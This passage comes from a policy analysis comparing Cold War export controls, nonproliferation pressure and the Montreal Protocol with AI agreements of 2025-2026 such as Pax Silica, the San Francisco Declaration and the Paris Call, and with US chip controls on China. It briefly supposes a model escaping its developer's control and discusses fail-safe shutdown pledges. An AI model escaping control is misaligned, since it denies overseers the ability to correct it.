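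Lind and Mastanduno argue that such quarrels are hard to avoid. The list of banned goods tends to grow, which makes it harder to enforce and gives members more reason to cheat. The leading country then pressures its allies, and the alliance suffers.

The best-known breach came in 1983 and 1984, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for shaping submarine propellers in a deal worth $17 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied computer controls. The buyer was a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Smoother propellers made submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track.

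A company that obeyed the export rules lost business without keeping the machines out of Soviet hands. Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar offer in the mid-1970s and then watched a rival company in frustration, according to an inquiry described in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Norwegian investigators found French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines over ten years.

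Japan took more than a year to admit Toshiba's violation after the United States first raised it. According to an intelligence officer's account, the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), Tokyo rejected American evidence in December 1986, relying on information from Toshiba itself. The United States presented its case to CoCom in January 1987. Norway soon began a serious investigation, but Japan admitted nothing until the middle of the year, after press reports had aroused Congress. In August 1988, Congress passed sanctions against the firms over the administration's objections. The officer warns that intelligence agencies will often have strong evidence of a violation that they can't prove in court. A rival could probably deny a breach for even longer than this close ally did.

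Estimates of the damage are unreliable. Some in Washington put it at $30 billion, but that figure depended mainly on the claim that the whole American nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing. The US diplomat Darrow Godeski Merton calls that claim hyperbolic in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Toshiba said the Soviet Union already had the technology from France. It's also unclear whether quieter Soviet submarines made a nuclear war more likely. They could threaten NATO's ships more easily, but a country whose missile submarines are hard to find has less reason to fire first in a crisis.

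### Whether the embargo slowed Soviet weapons

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that limits on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he was judging his own programme. The economist Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. Lind and Mastanduno, who cite both, think the controls plausibly helped but can't separate their effects from the effects of Soviet inefficiency.

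The CIA was more doubtful in 1986, when it judged that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one and that export controls were only "possibly" a factor, according to Merton. The gap doesn't show what the controls achieved, because Soviet industry might have been nearly as far behind without them.

Soviet industry often failed to use the foreign technology it obtained. Merton cites a 1975 survey, taken years after Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. Many stood unused, and 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. Export controls do less harm to a country that can't use the technology it buys. Lind and Mastanduno warn that China is far better at absorbing foreign technology, so the American lead over the Soviet Union is weak evidence that similar controls would preserve a lead over China.

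In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a panel of experts on export controls reported that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology was massive and often effective. The panel still supported the controls, though it found some too costly, and said nobody could combine the costs and benefits into a single figure. A Hoover Institution review found that even studies designed to measure the controls' effect on Soviet technology had not found substantial evidence of a large effect.

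The embargo changed Soviet behaviour, pushing the country towards workarounds that did not make it a technological equal. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls on computers in the 1960s led to changes in Soviet technology policy. According to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, CoCom unintentionally led the Soviet Union to excel at smuggling and at copying foreign computers. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, thinks copying American chips kept Soviet industry behind, because each design was out of date by the time engineers had reproduced it.

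This evidence doesn't show that CoCom's embargo made the arms race more dangerous. The Soviet Union lobbied hard against the embargo, so the restrictions clearly hurt, but it had many other reasons to build weapons. The case offers little support for the claim that excluding a rival makes it race harder, and only modest support for the hope that exclusion gives the countries imposing it much more time.

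### Allies that gave up the bomb

The United States also used its alliances to restrain its allies. South Korea began working towards a nuclear weapon in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. It arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to withhold support for South Korea's nuclear power stations and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

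Taiwan had started its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964, using a research reactor from Canada. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but secret work continued. In January 1988, Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

Both governments gave up something they had planned and wanted soon after American threats. These cases are therefore better evidence than most treaty compliance or the statistics on security guarantees. The pressure worked because both governments depended on the United States for protection and nuclear supplies. It also had to continue for years because Taiwan didn't keep its first promise.

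Washington sometimes put other goals ahead of nuclear restraint. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews of work on nuclear history, the historian Hal Brands recalls that Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for the time being. The Soviet Union had invaded neighbouring Afghanistan, and the United States wanted Pakistan's help. A coalition leader could similarly set aside its objections to an ally that skipped AI safety tests if the ally supplied something the leader needed against China.

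A government that gives in may also want to avoid admitting what it was doing. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught seeking nuclear weapons are more likely to comply if they can deny having broken the rules. Denial is easier because nuclear technology also has peaceful uses. Vaynman and Volpe stress that AI's many uses make violations harder to identify. But those uses could also let a government close a banned project without public humiliation.

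### Nuclear suppliers, from 1975

Pressure on an ally achieves little if another supplier will sell it the same equipment. The French plant that South Korea wanted is one example. Another is India's first nuclear test, in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975, after the test, seven supplier countries that became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The seven were the United States, five of its allies and the Soviet Union, which was therefore setting export rules with the same governments that were denying it computers through CoCom.

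Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why rivals would cooperate in this way. Each superpower had found that an ally with its own bomb was harder to control. France had the bomb when it left NATO's military command in 1966, and China tested one after it had broken with Moscow. But if only one superpower had restrained its allies, the other would have gained an advantage. Coe and Vaynman argue that the two colluded, sharing the burden of forcing some countries to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This was feasible only because most countries complied voluntarily, as part of a wider bargain.

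Coe and Vaynman found support for this theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in the review forum, thinks they give too little weight to the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and because Moscow feared a West German bomb. If Nuti is right, a similar arrangement for AI would be harder to reach while one side believed it was far ahead.

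Either explanation supports the kind of cartel that Vaynman and Volpe propose. Countries that compete to build the most powerful systems could still agree not to sell dangerous ones to anyone else. The United States and China, for example, might both want to keep terrorist groups and unstable governments from buying a model that helps design biological weapons. Such an agreement would reduce misuse but wouldn't slow the race between the sellers, just as the suppliers' rules on civilian exports didn't limit the superpowers' own arsenals.

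The suppliers also made exceptions when other interests were strong enough. In 2008, they exempted India from their main condition at Washington's request, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted India as a trading partner and a counterweight to China.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The original agreement required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998, and members later agreed to phase them out entirely. The signatories included major producers on both sides of the Cold War: the United States and its allies, and the Soviet Union.

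Some of those producers expected to profit. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, changed its policy. By the late 1970s, its scientists had found several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. After British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the company expected strict American regulation. In September 1986, it publicly supported international limits.

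DuPont had commercial reasons to want other countries to follow the same rules. American producers had lost about 20% of the world market when the United States ended most uses of CFCs in aerosols, while European companies kept selling. CFCs earned little profit. DuPont was well placed to develop substitutes and expected them to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would buy them only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. Opinions differ on how far profit drove DuPont's decision. Smith (1998) notes that the company gave different explanations to different audiences, and that other companies in its trade association felt betrayed.

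Members of the Montreal Protocol also used trade restrictions to press other countries to join. From 1990, they banned imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later extended the ban to products such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) identifies South Korea's decision to join in 1992 as the clearest sign that this worked. South Korea's own production of these chemicals had risen from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European markets.

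An invented example shows why such a ban becomes more powerful as membership grows. Suppose a country would save $10 million by continuing to use CFCs, but would lose $1 million in profits for each member that stopped buying its goods. It would do better to stay out if there were five members, but to join if there were 15. Joining would then increase the losses of countries still outside. In the earlier example based on Barrett's work, by contrast, outsiders got the benefits for free.

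Despite the trade limits, the largest developing countries, India and China, said they would join only if richer countries helped with the cost. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund for this purpose, with an initial budget of $160 million and another $80 million for when the two countries joined. Developing countries also received ten extra years to comply. The OECD concludes that the fund brought in enough large countries that most of the rest joined because of the trade limits.

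Downs and colleagues' objection still applies to the early signatories, which had made many of their cuts before ratifying the protocol. South Korea, India and China are better evidence of its effect, since each had reasons to keep using CFCs and joined after others changed the terms. By 2018, the protocol had halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

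Violations occurred, but they were easier to detect than in the other cases. OECD reports that smugglers traded about 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year in the 1990s. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Other countries learned of the violation without having to inspect a factory. Emissions then fell again. EIA (2025), a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, nonetheless says the episode revealed several weaknesses in the protocol's institutions.

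Later trade agreements test more directly whether commerce and safety can support each other. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) found that countries used more ozone-destroying chemicals relative to their limits under the Montreal Protocol after signing ordinary regional trade deals, though most still complied with the protocol. Clauses on these chemicals offset the increase, even when the trade deal had no way to enforce them. Lundberg and colleagues think this may be because the clauses were tied to the protocol, which was binding. An AI trade pact might likewise need to refer to a separate safety agreement, and none with comparable force exists.

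The same study found that as limits on one group of chemicals tightened, countries used more hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Members did not agree to restrict them until 2016. A limit on the largest AI training runs could similarly push developers towards dangerous methods that need less computing power.

### What separated the helpful blocs from the harmful ones

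The table compares the agreements on three features. It leaves out the pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which came from one government and not from an agreement.

| Agreement | Could outsiders join? | Did members limit their own dangerous activity? | Could others see cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | No | They needed consent to use the bomb, but could build it freely | Rarely, because the whole project was secret |
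| CoCom | Some friendly countries, but not the Soviet bloc | No, they limited only exports | Often only years later |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, if existing members agreed | No, they limited only exports | Reactor sales were visible, but secret transfers were not |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, any country | Yes, they cut production and use | Yes, though sometimes late, by measuring the air |

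For catastrophic risk, the limits an agreement places on its own members matter most. Without them, a bloc can make its members stronger than a rival, but it reduces the danger only if they choose to be careful, and the Quebec Agreement shows that they may not. The Montreal Protocol reduced the danger directly because its members stopped making ozone-depleting chemicals.

An excluded country has an alternative to catching up if it can join the group. The Soviet Union could not have escaped CoCom's embargo without ceasing to be a military rival. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol exempted nonmembers from its trade limits if they could show they met its rules, so access depended mainly on a country's treatment of CFCs rather than its alliances. An AI coalition could copy this by offering chips to any country that ran the required safety tests, but its members would have to be willing to strengthen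 a military competitor.

These four cases can't show how much each feature contributed, because the most successful agreement had all three. Protecting the ozone layer was also easier than controlling AI would be, because no country could use CFCs to defeat another and a few companies made most of them.

Among AI agreements, the San Francisco Declaration most resembles CoCom. Its reported commitments cover protecting technology and supply chains, not how carefully members develop AI. It is more open than CoCom was, since India and the United Arab Emirates have signed, but China has no obvious way to join. The Shenzhen understanding covers the parties' own conduct, but neither could easily tell if the other broke it. Amodei's June 2026 proposal most resembles the Montreal Protocol because it includes common tests and gradual admission, but governments have not adopted it.

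Commercial interest could favour safety in AI, as it did with CFCs. A large company that already runs expensive tests might welcome a law that made its competitors run them too. But CFCs made up only a small part of a refrigerator's price, so manufacturers could switch to a more expensive chemical without losing many customers. A limit on the most capable AI models would restrict the product itself, and no company has a safer substitute that does the same work.

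## What the AI agreements signed so far say

Since 2024, governments have signed AI agreements to promote trade, protect technology and improve safety, and one agreement often serves more than one of these aims. Titles are a poor guide to what governments promised, so it is better to sort the individual clauses. Nearly all of them belong to one of four kinds:

- *Trade and investment:* promises to fund AI, sell it or help people adopt it.
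- *Protection:* promises to guard technology and supply chains against theft, interference or dependence on a rival.
- *Safety knowledge:* joint testing, shared research, and alerts about serious incidents.
- *Limits:* rules that could stop someone developing or deploying an AI system.

The difference between sharing knowledge and accepting limits is easy to miss in a diplomatic text. Two governments that agree to test a model together and publish the results are sharing knowledge, but they are accepting a limit only if a bad result would stop the model's release.

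### Trade and investment

In autumn 2025, the United States signed "technology prosperity deals" with Britain, Japan and South Korea. All three are non-binding memorandums that cover AI and other technologies, such as quantum computing. Each pair of governments promised to develop AI policies that favour innovation and to promote exports of AI technology, from chips to finished applications. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain to coincide with the British deal.

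The same deals include cooperation on testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates advanced models, is to work with the AI institutes of all three partners on better ways to measure what such models can do. But the British memorandum was due to take effect only alongside progress on a wider trade deal, so a tariff dispute could delay the testing work even if both governments wanted it to continue.

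Pax Silica began with a declaration that seven countries signed in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two figures agree if Taiwan takes part without having signed, as it did earlier in 2026, according to the Atlantic Council.

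Members of the US-launched Pax Silica initiative want to secure every stage of production, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports the State Department's claim that countries had never before organised around these resources as shared strategic assets. The stated goal is economic, as members want every part of the AI supply chain to share in the "economic value and growth".

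Carnegie Endowment (2026), which quotes that passage, also counts seven uses of "artificial intelligence" in the declaration and one of "semiconductors". This supports its view that the pact was always more about AI than about chips. The count is a fair guide to the pact's subject but doesn't show what members promised to do, since a pact to test AI and a pact to sell it could use these terms equally often.

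The Atlantic Council describes a "concierge" service that helps Pax Silica signatories buy American AI products. It also argues that a coalition that puts innovation first still needs standards, and suggests that Pax Silica could effectively become a single regulatory zone for AI. This would make products easier to sell across borders, but it would make AI safer only if the shared standards included safety tests.

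In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. According to ITIF, it focuses on wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This goes further than omitting safety, because a government could later cite the statement as a reason to reject mandatory tests. But "strict" is vague, and another government could argue that testing a handful of dangerous models doesn't count as strict regulation.

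### Protection of technology and supply chains

The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 has the most detailed protection clauses. The State Department's release, as Times of Oman reported it, lists ten signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Reports that mention nine count only America's partners.

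The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reports in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign in the same week. But on November 25, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine other signatories. Guancha also reports that some EU members feared the American rules were too broad and might restrict their freedom to regulate technology.

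Ten is fewer than half of Pax Silica's 25 signatories. That could mean governments are warier of more specific promises, as Downs and colleagues would expect. It could also reflect who attended the San Francisco meeting.

The Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration withdrew, put three of the ten, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, in the second of three tiers for access to AI computing power. The Atlantic Council reports that they objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the leaders. Pax Silica instead treats them as partners with something to contribute, such as Indian engineers or Emirati capital. A bloc that recruits this way can grow quickly, but it asks new members for useful resources rather than careful development of AI.

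The signatories agreed on two categories of things to protect:

- *Sensitive technologies* include software, materials, components and know-how, as well as finished goods.
- *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, transport, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The declaration's signatories promised to enforce their national protections more strongly and recognised the need to address economic coercion and "non-market" practices. The declaration doesn't name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, but Washington has long used both phrases to criticise Chinese trade policy.

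Five proposed working groups are supposed to carry out these promises. They cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. In its release, the State Department calls the technology "Super Intelligence", but none of the commitments it describes concerns whether people could control such a system. The security and resilience group could take up that question, or it could deal only with theft and sabotage.

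The declaration is a political commitment and doesn't impose tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories also have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China, according to Guancha. The European Commission confirmed to Euronews that the original Pax Silica declaration isn't legally binding either, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

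The initiative's funding is also unclear. In March 2026, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama, that would verify sensitive cargo cryptographically and use AI to flag suspicious shipments. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. If the system could trace AI chips reliably, it might help enforce export controls and also improve safety by helping to verify a limit on computing power. But China would have little reason to trust a tracking system run by its rival.

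### Joint testing, shared knowledge and alerts

Government institutes that test AI have an international group. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members that included the United States, Britain, Japan, the European Union and Kenya, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members work together on research, testing and guidance, but joining does not limit what a country or its companies may build.

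The American and British institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names. This may reflect a change in political priorities, but it is weak evidence about the technical work. Nobody can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon without measuring what the model can do.

In April 2026, France and Japan addressed both safety and competition in the same statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) lists cooperation on the safety and security risks of AI models alongside stronger supply chains, joint research and closer links between companies. The two governments also agreed that military AI brings both benefits and problems. An agreement between allies can therefore include safety without giving up commercial aims, although the published summary contains goals rather than specific duties.

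The most detailed safety commitments are in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on November 9, 2026. The list of signatories changed within a day:

- *November 9:* Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands had signed, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).
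- *November 10:* Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It listed nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Of the four American companies that Goldstein and Salib placed at the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google and Meta did not. The Paris Call therefore includes promises from some of the most advanced developers, but not from the US government, which has authority over them.

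The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They want it to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. If they do, a regulator in Norway could compare two models without repeating every test. But Armstrong and colleagues' warning also applies here, since competitors may learn from the published results how close they are to the lead.

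Other passages are much weaker. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not agree to set one up. Governments made a firmer promise that whistleblowers will have confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

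The versions of the text also differ on verification. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add verification. This addition changes little in practice, because nothing else in the text gives one government a way to check what happens in another country's laboratories.

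### Limits on developing and deploying AI

Limits are the rarest kind of clause. The closest thing to a limit in the Paris Call is a promise by developers to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, even in training or when only their own staff use them. These mechanisms could be valuable in an emergency, but the signatories did not agree on when anyone must use them, so a developer could keep the promise without ever pausing anything.

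The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this requires depends on the country, and a company has nothing to comply with where no such standards exist. If the standards are demanding, the pledge adds an international promise to a duty the company already has. Stanciuc notes that the signatories have no shared limits on acceptable risk, and reports the view of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the Paris Call lacks force.

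The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only binding treaty among the main agreements. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Israel were among the first to sign. The convention binds only those that ratify it. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

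Parties to the convention must ensure that activities involving AI are "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". They must assess and reduce risks. They must also consider banning or suspending uses they judge incompatible with those values, but they are not required to do so. They have some choice in how they apply the convention's principles to private companies.

The convention's exemptions matter more for catastrophic risk. It leaves out national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. A government could therefore comply while rushing to develop autonomous weapons, and a company could train a dangerous model for months before the convention applied. The Paris Call covers training and internal use, but it isn't binding.

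None of these agreements caps the size of a training run, sets a minimum testing period or defines a level of risk at which developers must stop. Those are the measures that would most clearly slow a deployment race. The agreements also don't give governments the power to block dangerous models, a power Amodei has proposed.

### The agreements compared

The table sorts the clauses by what the parties would have to do to comply. For the AI Opportunity Statement, it relies on summaries by ITIF and MLex.

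| Agreement | Trade and investment | Protection | Safety knowledge | Limits | Wording | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US technology prosperity deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea (2025) | Yes | Some, such as research security | Yes, between testing institutes | No | "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | No |
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | "economic value and growth will flow" | No |
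| AI Opportunity Statement (June 2026) | Yes | Not a focus | Not a focus | No, it favours lighter rules | "pro-growth policies over strict regulations" (MLex's summary) | No |
| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Some, through working groups | Yes | No joint testing reported | No | "strengthened by the vigilance of all" | No |
| France–Japan statement (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No | "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" (translated) | No |
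| International network of testing institutes (2024, since renamed) | No | No | Yes | No | "evaluation methods and results more comparable" (from the Paris Call) | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No | No | Some, through risk assessment | Weak, with exemptions for defence and most research | "fully consistent with human rights" | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Only as a general aim | No | Yes | Weak, a means of shutdown but no duty to use it | "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" | No |

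American-led agreements concentrate on trade and protection, while most safety commitments are in texts that the United States did not lead. The testing clauses in the technology prosperity deals are an exception. Joining an American supply-chain bloc evidently doesn't stop a government from making safety commitments elsewhere. By mid-November, Japan and the United Kingdom had signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call, and Finland and the Netherlands had joined both Pax Silica and the Paris Call.

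### What the wording can't settle

Some non-binding promises are easier to keep than others, a difference the "Binding?" column doesn't show. CoCom operated for 45 years without a treaty because its members could enforce the embargo through their own export laws. Many signatories of the San Francisco Declaration could likewise act on it using their existing laws on exports and foreign investment.

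Few governments have comparable powers over the development of advanced AI. A government that wanted to act on the Paris Call might first have to pass a law, set up a regulator and hire people who can test the models. Protection clauses could therefore have more effect than safety clauses, even when neither is binding.

A trade agreement can still help with safety in ways its text never mentions. Suppose officials from ten countries meet every month to discuss stolen chip designs. They learn whom to call in a crisis and which partners keep secrets. If one of them later discovers that a model has escaped its developer's control, the warning may reach the others faster than it would through an alert system that was agreed on but never put into practice. A researcher would need records of the meetings and of what officials told one another to find out whether this happens, and the declaration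 contains neither.

A safety pledge can also be empty because its signatories already planned to do what it requires. Developers that already commissioned outside tests could sign the Paris Call without changing their plans, and its reference to existing practices makes this easier. The selection problem affects an agreement's wording as well as its membership, because governments and companies can negotiate until the text requires only what they were going to do anyway.

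Even an empty pledge may have some use. Once a company has publicly promised that it can shut down its models, journalists and employees can ask for evidence, and a competitor that hasn't signed may have to explain why. Campaigners used the non-binding human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki Accords against the Soviet government in this way. But they could point to prisoners and banned books, and outsiders would find it much harder to notice that a company had skipped an internal test.

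### China's objection and its alternative

China responded to the San Francisco Declaration within a day. According to Guancha, its foreign ministry said on November 16 that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily went further and accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

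Chinese commentators also appeal to America's partners. Ding Chun, who directs a centre for European studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that membership of Pax Silica could expose Europe to American rules on chips and force it to buy more American products. France has similarly described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to the Euronews report that Tao cites. The concern about dependence therefore extends beyond China, although Beijing has an obvious interest in keeping European customers and suppliers out of a rival bloc.

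The State Department called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that "is not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The Atlantic Council accepts that the aim is broader than denying technology to China, but notes that views on China vary within the Trump administration and that the initiative could still change direction. The State Department's claim would be easier to believe if membership depended on published conditions that China could meet.

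China's objection is relevant to the security dilemma but is weak evidence that the pact has made the race worse. A government would object to a commercial disadvantage as well as a military threat, and might use the same words for both. China also restricts exports when this suits it. In April 2025, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

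Premier Li Qiang proposed China's alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. At the same time, it published an action plan for global AI governance that calls for shared infrastructure and help for developing countries, as well as assessing risks and sharing information about threats.

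Most of the plan would fall under trade, investment or safety knowledge. It sets no limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build. An organisation open to every country would avoid the main drawback of a bloc, which is that rivals may fear being excluded. But open membership wouldn't by itself slow an AI race, and a headquarters in Shanghai could give China influence over standards and markets, much as Pax Silica gives the United States.

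China has signed broad statements on AI before, including the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which the United States, Britain and others also signed. It also signed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, which the American and British governments refused to endorse. China's dislike of closed groups explains its hostility to Pax Silica, but it less easily explains China's absence from the Paris Call, which Canada's government described as open to new endorsements.

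## How governments and companies have behaved since signing

The San Francisco Declaration is too recent for anyone to trace its effects. But the United States and several partners have restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making machines for years, long enough to compare China's conduct with what each side of the argument predicts.

### Chip controls and China's computing power

The United States imposed broad limits on selling AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since expanded them unevenly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Allies matter most for chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML produces the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and export restrictions stop it from selling them to China.

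Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that the first Trump administration pressed for the Dutch restriction and that the Biden administration worked with allies to restrict much more equipment. Some American lawmakers think the allies still do too little. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) mentions Senate proposals to make the Netherlands and Japan match US restrictions.

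Chinese companies can get around a ban on buying chips by renting computing power from data centres abroad. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap:

- *Rented computing power.* Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million on an official scale of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.
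- *Existing customers.* Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.
- *Third countries.* Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Most American-owned companies there are exempt.

Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before, so joining the bloc didn't guarantee easy access to chips. American investigators had been looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

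China has much less computing power than the United States. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI attributes the difference to chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Electricity doesn't explain it, since China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024, by Chhabra's figures. But a comparison of two sites doesn't measure national totals, and it leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

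Supporters of the controls see this gap as evidence that they work. Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably produced about a hundred times as many. Those figures came from US officials responsible for the controls. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report naming Chhabra among the people behind the 2022 controls. Chhabra also said China still depended on foreign chips after more than a decade of heavy investment, but much of that investment came before 2022, so some of the gap would probably exist without the controls.

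Nvidia calls the controls misguided, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but recent events give the argument some support. The United States had eased its controls on the H200 by May 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Bessent reported few orders in November, which suggests that the controls were not the only thing keeping Chinese companies from buying American chips.

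The low demand could mean that the controls had pushed China towards its own chips and were eased too late to reverse this. Or Beijing may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, as Chhabra believes. Buyers may also have held back because the H200 is only a second-tier Nvidia chip, or because Washington could stop sales again.

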